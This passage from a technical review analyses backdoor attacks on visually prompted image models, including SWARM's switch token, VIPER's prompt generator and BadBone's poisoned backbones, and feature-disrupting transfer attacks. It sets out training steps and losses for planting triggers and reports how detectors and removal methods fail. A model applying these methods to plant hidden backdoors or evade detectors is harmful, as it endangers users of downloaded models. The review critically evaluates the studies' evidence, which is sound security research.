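| SmallNORB azimuth (toy photographs) | 11.96% | 13.55% | 13.43% | 9.95% | 99.06% |
| Average of 17 | 61.48% | 61.50% | 60.82% | 59.95% | 97.90% |

Clean mode reduces accuracy very little on average, but the trigger lowers accuracy on KITTI by 6.6 points in this mode. Backdoor mode lowers accuracy by more than 3 points on four of the 17 datasets, including SUN397 and Flowers102. Attack success is always at least 95%, but it means little on SmallNORB, where the model was nearly useless before the attack.

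Four older backdoor attacks, adapted to train only the prompt, had average success rates between 58.74% and 96.32% and lowered clean accuracy further. Most of them used triggers that were not optimised for the model. TUAP is a fairer comparison because it also learns its trigger, though it has no switch. It averaged 92.39% attack success and 57.27% clean accuracy.

Learning the trigger matters because the same pattern has to be harmless in one mode and effective in the other. When Yang and colleagues replaced the learned trigger with fixed random noise on CIFAR-100, attack success in backdoor mode was 86.72%, but clean accuracy was only 28.21%. When they removed the switch token, the model classified 66.38% of triggered CIFAR-100 images as the target class and 25.91% correctly. This failure is predictable because, without the switch, the clean loss and the backdoor loss require different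 outputs for the same input.

### Detectors and the missing token

Yang and colleagues ran STRIP and three other detectors on SWARM in clean mode, with the switch off. All four alter an image and check whether the prediction responds abnormally. Scale-Up multiplies the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same, TeCo does a similar check with corruptions such as blur and fog, and Patch Processing alters the image's patches. In clean mode the trigger hardly affects the prediction, so a triggered image responds to these changes like any other image.

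The detectors performed about as well as random guessing. Averaged over four datasets, the AUC was 0.49 for Scale-Up and 0.50 for Patch Processing. STRIP, set to reject 5% of clean images, accepted more than 95% of triggered ones, about the same as if it had rejected 5% of images at random.

These tests show that the backdoor is hidden while the switch is off, but not that it is hard to detect while the switch is on. The older attacks had no clean mode, so the detectors were tested on them while the backdoor was active. Patch Processing did little better on those attacks, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.59, so its failure on SWARM is weak evidence that the switch hides the backdoor. A customer who screened live images with STRIP would be testing the model in backdoor mode, which nobody tried. On BadVisualPrompt's CLIP prompt, STRIP stopped nearly 97% of images with a learned trigger. Yang and colleagues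 argue that customers can't practically run defences often enough to catch the brief periods when the switch is on.

An easier check might be to store the model's answers to some clean images and resubmit the same images later. On SUN397, the switch lowers clean accuracy from 47.41% to 43.53%, so it must change the answer for at least 3.88% of the test images. If the service otherwise always gives the same answer to the same image, resubmitting 100 typical images while the switch is on would reveal at least one changed answer about 98% of the time. On CIFAR-100 the accuracies are almost identical, so the check might need far more images. An ordinary model update would also change some answers.

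Attempts to remove the backdoor failed for the same reason the detectors did. The customer can only retune the tokens that are present, and the provider attaches the switch token afterwards. Yang and colleagues retuned the prompts on 1,000 extra clean images, using ordinary fine-tuning and two backdoor-removal methods, NAD and I-BAU. Attack success stayed above 95% on all four datasets tested, even though retuning had changed the tokens the switch was trained with.

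Under this threat model, the switch gives the attacker only limited extra power, because a provider who can attach a token at will could also swap in a whole backdoored prompt or return false answers. The switch would be more useful to an intruder who can edit the stored prompt but not the rest of the service.

### VIPER's prompt generator

*Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes VIPER, a backdoor attack that doesn't rely on a separate hidden mode. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes a free add-on that improves a vision transformer's accuracy. The add-on is a two-layer network that generates prompt tokens. At each of layers 3, 6 and 9 of a frozen ViT-B/16, it reads the transformer's internal representation of the image and produces eight tokens, which join the sequence for the next layer. It has 2.3 million parameters and adds 0.06 milliseconds to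 a 5.16-millisecond prediction.

A generator can produce helpful tokens for clean images and harmful ones for triggered images, whereas a fixed prompt gives every image the same tokens. Training alternates between updating the generator and updating the trigger, using the same two-term loss as BadVisualPrompt with both terms weighted equally. Liu and colleagues used 16 training images per class and limited the trigger to 4/255.

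*BadCLIP* put a backdoor in a generator of image-specific prompts before the VIPER paper presented its attack as the first built on a dynamic prompt architecture. BadCLIP's generator supplies tokens to CLIP's text encoder, so VIPER could be the first only for prompts on the image side.

The table compares VIPER with fixed tokens that Liu and colleagues trained with the same kind of trigger, and with the figures they give for SWARM. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

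| Dataset | VIPER | Fixed tokens | SWARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.44%, 100.00% | 90.85%, 99.90% | 83.51%, 99.94% |
| Caltech101 | 93.28%, 100.00% | 90.50%, 100.00% | 82.63%, 96.58% |
| OxfordPets | 94.36%, 99.79% | 87.91%, 99.86% | 86.02%, 98.53% |
| Food101 | 89.95%, 99.99% | 76.56%, 100.00% | 57.10%, 99.95% |
| DTD | 75.23%, 99.75% | 70.39%, 99.73% | 62.11%, 95.11% |
| UCF101 (actions) | 82.37%, 100.00% | 80.66%, 99.95% | 78.92%, 97.62% |
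| Average | 87.77%, 99.92% | 82.81%, 99.90% | 75.05%, 97.96% |

The fixed tokens already had an attack success rate of 99.90%, so the generator's advantage is in clean accuracy, which is 5 points higher on average. VIPER beats SWARM by 12.7 points, but 7.8 of those points can't be due to the generator, because the fixed tokens beat SWARM by that much without it. Differences in training are a likely cause. The SWARM figures for Caltech101, OxfordPets and DTD are identical to the backdoor-mode results that Yang and colleagues published, which came from 800 training images per dataset. Sixteen images per class is about 1,600 images for Caltech101, but only 592 for the 37 breeds in OxfordPets.

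The comparison also lacks a generator trained without a backdoor. VIPER raises accuracy on ImageNet100 from the unmodified model's 86.16% to 91.44%, but a clean generator might raise it further, so the backdoor's own effect on accuracy is unknown.

### The claim of functional fusion

Liu and colleagues claim that training packs the useful and harmful functions into the same few weights of the generator, an effect they call functional fusion. A defender would then face a "hostage dilemma", because removing the backdoor would also destroy the useful function. The conference abstract of *Exposing Functional Fusion* calls this dilemma "unsolvable", while another version of the paper calls it only "formidable".

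In the trained generator, 94.49% of the weights are almost exactly zero. Liu and colleagues divided the rest into a core, made up of the largest 5%, and a periphery, and tested each part alone on ImageNet100. The core contains roughly 6,000 weights, or 0.27% of the total.

| Weights kept | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Whole generator | 91.44% | 100.00% |
| Core only | 91.10% | 100.00% |
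| Periphery only | 86.40% | 1.52% |
| No generator | 86.16% | 0.00% |

Both functions clearly depend on the core, but the test doesn't show that they depend on the same weights within it. If half of the core raised accuracy and the other half carried the backdoor, removing the whole core would give the same result. The dilemma also looks mild in the table, since deleting the core nearly eliminates the attack and lowers accuracy by 5 points, to its level before the victim installed the add-on.

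To test whether the functions can be separated, Liu and colleagues trained the generator for one more epoch on triggered images with random labels. Attack success fell from 100% to zero, and clean accuracy fell from 91.44% to 2.52%. They interpret the joint collapse as proof that the functions are entangled. But a triggered image looks almost identical to a clean one, so training on random labels also teaches the model to answer randomly on clean images. With 100 classes, 2.52% is close to chance and far below the model's accuracy without the generator. Training on triggered images with their correct labels would be a better test, since it could remove the backdoor without teaching wrong answers.

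#### The theoretical argument

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that fusion is inevitable. They approximate the generator as linear in its weights $\phi$ and the loss as a squared error. The matrix $C$ describes how the weights affect the outputs for clean and triggered images together, $Y$ contains the desired outputs, and training solves

$$\min_\phi\; \lVert C\phi - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

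The solution can be split into independent directions in the space of weights. Along direction $j$, its size is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j^2+\lambda}\,(u_j^\top Y)$$

where $\sigma_j$ measures how strongly that direction affects the outputs, and $u_j^\top Y$ how much the desired outputs call for it. Directions that affect both clean and triggered images tend to have a large $\sigma_j$. The proof then says that a larger $\sigma_j$ gives a larger $\alpha_j$, so the solution concentrates on the shared directions.

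That step is wrong in general. The fraction grows only until $\sigma_j = \sqrt{\lambda}$, then shrinks. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.50 for $\sigma_j = 1 but 0.24 for $\sigma_j = 4$, because a direction with a strong effect needs less weight to produce a given output. Even if the solution favoured shared directions, a direction can combine thousands of weights, so this would not explain why a few individual weights are large. The proof also shows only that removing important weights raises the sum of the two losses, which can happen when the attack gets worse without a drop in clean accuracy. Fusion may still happen in practice, but the argument doesn't prove that it must.

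### Defences tried on VIPER

The pruning test is the main evidence that VIPER resists removal. Attack success stayed near 100% after Liu and colleagues pruned 90% of the generator, while a comparison backdoor in LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, collapsed after 60% pruning. Pruning normally removes the smallest weights first. If their pruning did too, removing 90% would delete only weights that were already almost zero, since 94.49% are. The attack also survives the removal of 99.73% of the weights in the core-only result, as long as the largest ones stay.

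Neural Cleanse also failed to detect VIPER's backdoor. Its reconstructed masks were nearly the same size for every class, about 825, and it flagged class 18 when the real target was class 0. The pattern it reconstructed worked on only 14.53% of images. It probably failed because it searches for a small patch, while VIPER's trigger is a faint change to the whole image. *BadCLIP* evaded Neural Cleanse with a similar trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* tests a harder, adaptive version of BadCLIP, whose backdoor is meant to respond only to one exact pattern.

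Liu and colleagues also plotted the features that the model with the generator produced for triggered images, and found that they merged with those of the target class. They conclude that detectors that look for unusual features would fail, but they did not test one. They also did not try STRIP or ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, the two checks a victim could most easily apply to a downloaded add-on. They ran all their defence tests on ImageNet100.

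### Prompts and triggers on new datasets

Yang and colleagues trained new tokens and a new trigger for each of the 17 datasets they used to test SWARM, and did not try them on any other dataset. Liu and colleagues tested transfer by training VIPER's generator and trigger on ImageNet100 alone, then using both on five other datasets without retraining.

| Dataset | Accuracy without VIPER | Accuracy with VIPER | Attack success |
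|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 94.10% | 93.56% | 99.89% |
| OxfordPets | 96.87% | 96.92% | 100.00% |
| Food101 | 90.97% | 88.68% | 99.93% |
| DTD | 59.78% | 57.97% | 100.00% |
| UCF101 | 73.93% | 70.04% | 100.00% |

The backdoor transferred almost perfectly, but the add-on lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets, so a victim who tested it on their own images would have little reason to keep it. This result is also some evidence against strong fusion of the harmful and useful functions, since the backdoor kept working where the add-on no longer improved accuracy.

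Liu and colleagues do not explain how a model trained on ImageNet100 classified the new datasets or which class the attack targeted in each. The unmodified model scored 96.87% on OxfordPets, higher than the 94.36% VIPER reached after training on that dataset, so the two experiments probably used different classifiers or test sets. Without those details, it is hard to judge whether the attack would work on a victim who trains their own final layer.

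*BadCLIP* reports a similar transfer result in more detail. A generator and trigger trained on ImageNet had an average attack success rate of 99.98% on ten other datasets. The target was ImageNet's first class, which a victim's own list of classes would seldom contain. In a separate test on classes left out of training, attack success was 99.02% with the generator but only 2.21% with fixed text tokens. The fixed tokens had succeeded on 95.31% of images from the training classes. Image-specific prompts may therefore explain why the backdoor generalises, at least on CLIP's text side. VIPER's transfer test had no fixed-token comparison.

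Another attack transfers a trigger instead of a finished prompt. *Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) targets continual learning, where a model learns new classes in stages from several data suppliers. The victim keeps a pool of prompts for a frozen vision transformer and usually selects the few that best match each image. The attacker supplies the images for one class and doesn't have the rest of the victim's data, so they train a substitute model on their own images and another dataset. They then use this model to optimise a trigger, which they add to 25 of the images they supply, leaving the labels correct.

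The attack succeeded on at least 99.93% of triggered images when the substitute dataset was TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100 and the victim learned the bird dataset CUB200. Its lowest success rate was 71.27%, against a method that blends all the prompts in the pool, when the victim learned ImageNet-R in 20 stages. The trigger is much stronger than SWARM's or VIPER's. Its perturbation stays within 16/255 during poisoning, but the attacker triples it at test time.

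Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the trigger was only an adversarial perturbation by testing it on models that had never seen poisoned data. A trigger optimised with the usual cross-entropy loss sent between 34% and 97% of images to the target class on these clean models. With a loss that scores each class separately, which reduces the pressure to push the target's score far above the others, the figure fell to zero. SWARM's clean mode is a similar check, because its trigger has little effect without the switch. VIPER's trigger had no success on the unmodified model for ImageNet100, but Liu and colleagues do not report this control for the five new datasets.

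## A poisoned backbone that corrupts the prompts learned on it

BadVisualPrompt, SWARM and VIPER all rely on someone else supplying the prompt or the network that generates it, so a customer who learns their own prompt is safe from them. *BadBone*, by Ziqing Yang, Rui Wen and colleagues, targets that customer by putting the backdoor in the weights of a published backbone, where it remains after the customer learns a new pixel prompt on clean images.

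The attack is designed for joint activation, in which the backdoor acts only when an image has both a learned prompt and the trigger. Someone who tests the backbone alone should therefore find nothing wrong. A ReLU unit can implement this rule, as in the BadVisualPrompt example, if its summed input is positive only when both are present.

### Simulating the victim and poisoning the weights

The attacker prepares the weights for the victim's future prompt by simulating the victim's training on a shadow dataset, a set of images similar to the victim's. In the main experiments, the attacker and the victim each had a different half of the training images of CIFAR-10, SVHN or EuroSAT.

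The targeted attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker stamps a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on the bottom right corner of 5,000 shadow images and changes their labels to the target class. They also set aside 5,000 clean shadow images and 50,000 ImageNet images, all with correct labels.
2. They freeze the backbone and train a 30-pixel border prompt on the shadow dataset, as the victim later will.
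3. They freeze that prompt and fine-tune the backbone's weights for 10 epochs on the triggered, clean and ImageNet images.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 once with the new weights, then publish the backbone and discard the prompt.

The loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trigger}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretrain}}$$

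Each term is the cross-entropy on one of the three sets of images, and all three weights are 1 by default. The first term plants the backdoor, the second keeps the prompted model accurate on the victim's task, and the third preserves the backbone's accuracy on ImageNet. On a ResNet-18 poisoned for CIFAR-10, leaving out the second term cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.50%, which is about chance. Leaving out the third cut ImageNet accuracy from 69.76% to 5.78%.

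This is a two-level optimisation problem because the best weights depend on the prompt, and the best prompt depends on the weights. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\delta$ for the prompt, the attacker would ideally solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}\big(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}}(\theta, \delta)$$

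Here $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the prompt the victim would learn on a backbone with weights $\theta$. Yang, Wen and colleagues write the two levels in the opposite order, with the prompt on the outside. The order makes little practical difference because their algorithm alternates between the two levels and never calculates how a change in the weights would alter the victim's prompt.

The second round raised attack success on the ResNet-18 from 79.72% to 97.64%. The simulated prompt can barely have changed in that round, because its learning rate was 0.001, compared with 40 in the first. Much of the gain may therefore come from ten more epochs of poisoning rather than from a better simulated prompt. The whole attack on this network took about 11.5 hours on one A100 GPU, nearly all of it spent fine-tuning the backbone.

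### The targeted attack

Yang, Wen and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and BiT-M. The target classes were "automobile" for CIFAR-10, the digit 1 for SVHN and "annual crop" for EuroSAT. Attack success means the same as it does for BadVisualPrompt. The table covers ResNet-50. Each cell shows the figure for a clean backbone, then the figure for a poisoned one.

| Task | Attack success | Accuracy on the task | ImageNet accuracy |
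|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.44% → 98.66% | 51.58% → 91.04% | 76.15% → 72.03% |
| SVHN | 22.96% → 99.19% | 57.91% → 93.16% | 76.15% → 71.90% |
| EuroSAT | 10.68% → 96.92% | 75.68% → 95.48% | 76.15% → 72.03% |

The poisoned backbone performs much better on the victim's task than the clean one, because the clean term trains all of the backbone's weights on images like the victim's, while the victim trains only a border. A customer comparing several backbones on CIFAR-10 would therefore probably choose the poisoned one.

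The loss of about 4 points on ImageNet is easier to notice. A user can compare the backbone's accuracy with the well-known published figure for a standard ResNet-50, and on the 50,000 validation images chance would shift the result by only about 0.2 points. This comparison isn't possible if the provider advertises the backbone as a new model with no published accuracy.

The attack doesn't need many images. Its success rate on the ResNet-18 was 98.60% with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, and 91.44% with 10,000 of each. A trigger in the centre of the image had a 99.04% success rate, whereas BadVisualPrompt mostly failed with a central trigger because it could change only the border.

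### The untargeted attack

In the untargeted version, the trigger should make the model give any wrong answer. Only the labels of the triggered images change. Next-class flipping gives each of these images the label of the following class, so airplanes are labelled as automobiles, and trucks, the last class, are labelled as airplanes. Random flipping gives each one a random wrong label.

Yang, Wen and colleagues compare the error rates on triggered images for models with poisoned and clean backbones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, these rates are 94.88% and 49.20%, respectively. The comparison understates the trigger's effect because the clean prompted model already misclassifies nearly half of all images. The table instead compares the poisoned model's error rates on clean and triggered images, for ResNet-50 with next-class flipping.

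| Task | Errors on clean images | Errors on triggered images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.08% | 94.88% | 71.81% |
| SVHN | 5.90% | 97.30% | 71.91% |
| EuroSAT | 3.80% | 95.52% | 71.86% |

The error rate on triggered CIFAR-10 images is higher than the 90% expected from random guessing, so the model must still recognise many of the objects but predict the wrong class.

On the ResNet-18, random flipping caused errors on 65.06% of triggered images, compared with 92.38% for next-class flipping. The trigger loss may explain the gap. A network that learns the next-class rule can bring this loss close to zero. Random wrong labels follow no rule, so the best general strategy is to spread the prediction evenly over the nine wrong classes, which gives a loss of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$. A network that ignores the picture and spreads its prediction over all ten classes has a loss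 of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so learning to avoid the correct class lowers the loss by only about 0.1.

### Evidence for joint activation

The prompted model's high accuracy on clean images shows that the prompt alone doesn't set off the backdoor. To test the trigger alone, Yang, Wen and colleagues stamped it on the ImageNet validation images and ran them through the backbone without a prompt. The CIFAR-poisoned ResNet-18 assigned 0.10% of them to the target class, the same share as a clean backbone. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of these images, so this is the share expected if the trigger has no effect.

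That test removes the prompt, but it also replaces the CIFAR-10 images with ImageNet images. The backdoor may have stayed dormant because it responds only to images like those used for poisoning. Running triggered CIFAR-10 images through the backbone without a prompt would have shown whether the backdoor needs the prompt.

The error rates in the same test are also hard to explain. On triggered ImageNet images, the clean and poisoned ResNet-50 both have an error rate of exactly 24.16%. Without the trigger, the poisoned one has an error rate of 27.97%. If these figures are right, adding a white square improves its accuracy by nearly 4 points. One possible cause is that both measurements on triggered images used the clean weights by mistake. Until someone repeats the test, joint activation is better seen as a design goal than as an established property of the attack.

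BadBone's loss doesn't directly require joint activation either. SWARM's clean loss trained the model to classify triggered images correctly when the switch token was absent. BadBone has no equivalent term for triggered images without a prompt and relies on the pretraining term to keep the backbone's behaviour normal.

### Other prompt shapes and architectures

The attacker trains with a border prompt, but the victim may use a prompt of a different shape. In one test, the victim learned a 30 by 30 pixel patch at a fixed position on the same CIFAR-poisoned ResNet-18, and the attack still succeeded on 97.28% of images. The attack also worked with a patch at random positions. In both cases, clean accuracy was higher than with a clean backbone.

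The patch has only 900 pixels, compared with 23,280 in the border, so the backdoor can't depend much on the details of the prompt the attacker rehearsed with. This helps the attacker, who can't predict those details. But it also means the backdoor could need no prompt at all, which again makes the missing CIFAR-10 test important.

Yang, Wen and colleagues also tested the attack on a different architecture, the Instagram ResNeXt. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 92.47%, up from 4.55% with a clean backbone, and clean accuracy rose from 62.10% to 78.27%. They poisoned this network separately, so the test doesn't show that a backdoor can transfer from one network to another. All four backbones they tested are convolutional. They expect the method to work on CLIP's image encoder with a different clean loss, but did not try it.

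### Other datasets

In the main experiments, the attacker's and the victim's images came from the same dataset. Two further tests kept CIFAR-10 as the victim's task but took the attacker's images from STL-10 in one and UTKFace in the other. STL-10 contains similar photographs and shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. UTKFace contains faces, which the attacker used for a two-class gender task with "female" as the target. The table's figures are all for ResNet-18 and the targeted attack.

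| Attacker's images | Attack success | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 17.02% | 54.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.64% | 85.88% |
| STL-10 | 97.64% | 54.16% |
| UTKFace | 79.26% | 11.50% |

With STL-10, the backdoor worked and the victim lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the poisoned backbone was no longer better than a clean one. Its ImageNet accuracy was 66.37%, about 3 points below the clean backbone's. The attack success rate matches the CIFAR-10 figure to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

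The untargeted attack was weaker when the attacker used STL-10 images instead of CIFAR-10 images. With STL-10, the prompted model's error rate rose 21 points, from 53.42% on clean CIFAR-10 images to 74.74% on triggered ones. The rise was 79 points when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images.

The UTKFace result is weak evidence of transfer, even though attack success was 79.26%. The model's accuracy of 11.50% on ten classes is close to chance, so the victim would discard it. The trigger may also account for little of the 79.26%. The attacker had trained the backbone to classify prompted images as one of two classes, the second of which was the target. If the prompted model still favoured those two classes on CIFAR-10, it would assign many images to the target class without any trigger. Yang, Wen and colleagues do not report how many clean images this model assigned to the target, which is needed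 to measure the trigger's effect.

### Six defences

Yang, Wen and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD are meant to detect a backdoor, and they ran these on the prompted model. NAD, CLP and D-BR are meant to remove a backdoor from the backbone, after which the victim learns a prompt as usual. They tested Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD and NAD on six poisoned models, one targeted and one untargeted for each of the three architectures, but tested CLP and D-BR only on a targeted ResNet-18.

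| Defence | Effect on the backdoor | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | missed all six models | unchanged |
| ABS | missed all six models | unchanged |
| MNTD | flagged both BiT-M models, missed most ResNets | unchanged |
| NAD | 99.10% attack success left on ResNet-50 | 91.04% → 81.72% |
| CLP | removed | 77.52% → 52.10% |
| D-BR | not removed | 77.52% → 13.94% |

#### Detection

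Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, well below its threshold of 2. Its failure on the three untargeted models is unsurprising, because it looks for a single class to which a trigger sends images from all the others, and next-class flipping has no such class. Its failure on the three targeted models is harder to explain, because they have a small fixed trigger and a single target, the kind of backdoor that Neural Cleanse was built to find.

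ABS stimulates individual neurons to different degrees while the network processes clean images. If a neuron looks suspicious, ABS tries to reconstruct a trigger for it. Yang, Wen and colleagues ran ABS on the 50 CIFAR-10 images supplied with the tool, and it classified all six models as clean.

For MNTD, they trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored example models, then used these to train 50 classifiers that label other models as clean or backdoored. The table gives the share of the 50 classifiers whose output was "backdoored".

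| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | BiT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 2% | 2% | 98% |
| Untargeted | 6% | 40% | 100% |

MNTD appears to work on BiT-M, but there is no comparison with clean BiT-M models. If the classifiers had learned to associate that architecture with attacks, they would flag the clean models too. MNTD did much better against BadVisualPrompt, but its training examples in that test came from the same attack.

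Yang, Wen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the backdoor's dormancy. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats this explanation and describes the clean scan results as coming from before activation. Dormancy can't explain the three detectors' failures, because they examined the model with its prompt attached. Only the trigger was missing, as it is in almost any backdoor test.

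#### Removal

Dormancy may explain why NAD failed. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backbone on clean data, then trains the original to focus on the same parts of each image as the copy. The clean data here was 50,000 ImageNet images without a prompt, so the training may never have activated the part of the network that responds to triggered CIFAR-10 images.

On the targeted ResNet-50, attack success rose slightly, from 98.66% to 99.10%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.03% to 65.40%. NAD did weaken the untargeted attack, cutting the error rate on triggered images from 94.88% to 86.72%. Across the six models, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5 to 13 points.

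CLP prunes channels that can react too strongly to small changes in their input, and it needs no data to find them. It removed the backdoor from the ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy from 77.52% to 52.10%, which Yang, Wen and colleagues count as a failure. However, a clean ResNet-18 with a prompt scores only 54.10%, so the victim loses the extra accuracy that came with the poisoned weights and ends up only 2 points below a clean backbone. CLP therefore looks like a success for someone who has no clean copy to download, though only one model supports this. The result may also not carry over exactly to the standard attack, because the ResNet-18 in the NAD test started from 85.88%, not 77.52%.

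D-BR relies on poisoned images being unusually sensitive to changes. It failed to remove the backdoor and left the model with only 13.94% accuracy.

#### Checks not included in the tests

All six defences examine or repair the model, and none screens incoming images. STRIP would be an obvious next test, because it caught nearly all images with BadVisualPrompt's small fixed trigger, and BadBone's white square is also small and fixed.

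A newer defence is designed for backdoors that stay inactive until someone modifies the model. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) proposes widening the gap on clean images between the scores of the backdoor class and the highest-scoring other class. For example, a trigger that raises the backdoor class's relative score by 5 points changes the answer if that class trails the correct one by 3 points, but not if it trails by 8.

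A victim could also use the prompt itself as a defence. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) propose this for backdoored CLIP models in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*. BadBone's simulated victim trains the prompt only for accuracy.

### What the attacker must know about the victim

Similar images are probably the easiest requirement to meet. The attacker needs only a few thousand, and STL-10 was close enough to CIFAR-10 for the targeted attack. Yang, Wen and colleagues argue that providers often know what their clients are building. That is plausible for a company that helps a client choose a model, but less so for a stranger who uploads a backbone to a public site, unless they target a common task such as reading road signs. Images resembling a hospital's scans or a factory's photographs of defects would be harder to get, and the tests don't show how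 different the images can be before the attack fails.

The attacker also needs to know the victim's classes and their order. In the STL-10 test, the attacker rearranged the classes to match CIFAR-10's. A private dataset may have any number of classes in any order, and a mismatch could make the model assign triggered images to a class the attacker didn't intend, or ruin its accuracy.

The victim must also use the label mapping the provider recommends, which assigns the new classes to arbitrary ImageNet classes. Yang, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may weaken otherwise, but argue that inexperienced victims will follow the instructions. Better mappings are common but might not protect the victim. A poisoned backbone has learned to classify CIFAR-10 images as ImageNet classes chosen by the attacker, so a frequency-based mapping could select those same classes.

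In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues describe a related attack that needs less information. They poison a CLIP model using only ImageNet images, and the victim's fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The attacker simulates several steps of that fine-tuning and computes the loss on the resulting weights. Unlike in BadBone, the gradients run back through the simulated steps, so the attacker accounts for how the victim's training will change the model. Another loss term keeps the poisoned model's outputs close to a clean model's before fine-tuning.

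On five datasets the attacker had not used, the trigger worked on at most 0.61% of images before fine-tuning and at least 99.16% afterwards. Clean accuracy stayed within 2 points of a clean model's. However, these victims fine-tuned the model with LoRA instead of learning prompts. In a separate test with prompt tuning, attack success was 94.14%, but that figure appears to come from an easier setting, in which the attacker had images from half of Caltech101's classes and the victim used the other half.

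Each test targeted the first class in the victim's dataset, and an attacker who knew nothing about the task could hardly choose that class. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore weaken BadBone's assumption about similar images more than its assumption about known classes. Help Net Security reports that security researchers have no record of BadBone in any deployed system.

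## Attacks built on the public backbone and used against prompted models

Even if nobody has tampered with a prompted model, an attacker can usually download its backbone. In the attacks in this section, the attacker uses that copy to compute a perturbation for each image, then sends the perturbed image to a target model without knowing its other details, which for a prompted model are the prompt, the label mapping and the training data. Such images usually fool models that keep the backbone frozen, but the studies showing this did not test models with visual prompts. The main study that did attack prompted models computed its transferred perturbations on an unrelated network.

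### Disrupting features without labels

An ordinary PGD attack lowers the score of the correct class, so it needs the victim's classes. An attacker who has only the backbone can instead disrupt the features that it passes on to the rest of the model, as Huang and colleagues did with the universal patterns of X-Transfer. For a single image $x$ with features $f(x)$, the attack solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

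The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The attack needs no labels because it compares the perturbed image with its clean version. The attacker minimises the cosine with PGD, usually after adding a little random noise, because without it the cosine starts at its maximum, where the gradient is zero.

The attacker may not need to know the rest of the model, as a small example shows. Suppose the backbone outputs two features, $f(x)$, and a secret final layer with weights $d$ predicts "cat" if $d\cdot f(x)$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The table shows how two possible final layers would classify a cat picture.

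| Features | Cosine with clean features | $d=(1,0)$ | $d=(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), clean | 1 | 4: cat | 5: cat |
| (−1, 4) | 0 | −1: dog | 3: cat |
| (−4, −1) | −1 | −4: dog | −5: dog |

Reversing the features changes the answer for any $d$, while rotating them by 90 degrees changes it only for some $d$. With more classes, more wrong answers could outscore the correct one.

The cosine can mislead if the features of all images share a large component. The features (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after subtracting their average, (10, 0), the cosine is −1. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the average features of a set of images before computing the cosine.

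Attacks work almost as well without labels. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) compared attacks with and without labels on ImageNet-style photographs, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. On a ViT-B/16, PGD with labels succeeded on 99.9% of images, and an attack on the features alone succeeded on 97.9%. Disrupting the transformer's attention as well as the features raised the latter to 98.4%. These attacks had full access to the victim's image encoder, so the results don't show how well a perturbation survives further training. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports, from tests on 24 tasks, that attacks without task knowledge also work on models built from public video backbones.

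### The Downstream Transfer Attack

Fine-tuning can change a backbone's features, so an attack on the original features may miss. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, looked for layers of a vision transformer where the damage carries over. Each layer of their main model outputs 197 tokens of 768 numbers. Their loss for layer $k$ is the cosine averaged over the set of tokens $T$:

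$$\mathcal{L}^k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} \cos\big(f^k(x)_t,\, f^k(x+\delta)_t\big)$$

Across the different layers attacked, the fine-tuned model made more errors when this loss was lower. An attacker can therefore use the backbone to estimate how well a perturbation will work, without querying the victim model.

The best layer to attack depended on how the backbone was pretrained. Among the methods that use no labels, it was one of the first three layers for MAE and one of layers 7 to 9 for DINO. For AugReg, which uses labels, it was one of the last two. The attack therefore tries the first layer and stops if the average cosine falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks layers 4 to 12 together, picks the four with the lowest cosines, and starts again on those four.

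The attacks had a budget of 10/255 and were tested on models adapted to ten datasets, including CIFAR-10, SVHN, aircraft and pet breeds. Some models had all their weights fine-tuned, while others kept the backbone frozen and used LoRA or AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable networks beside the transformer's layers. The table gives error rates averaged over the datasets and the three kinds of pretraining. These rates include the errors made without an attack, which are shown separately in the first column. The second column shows Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, and NRDM is an older attack on features.

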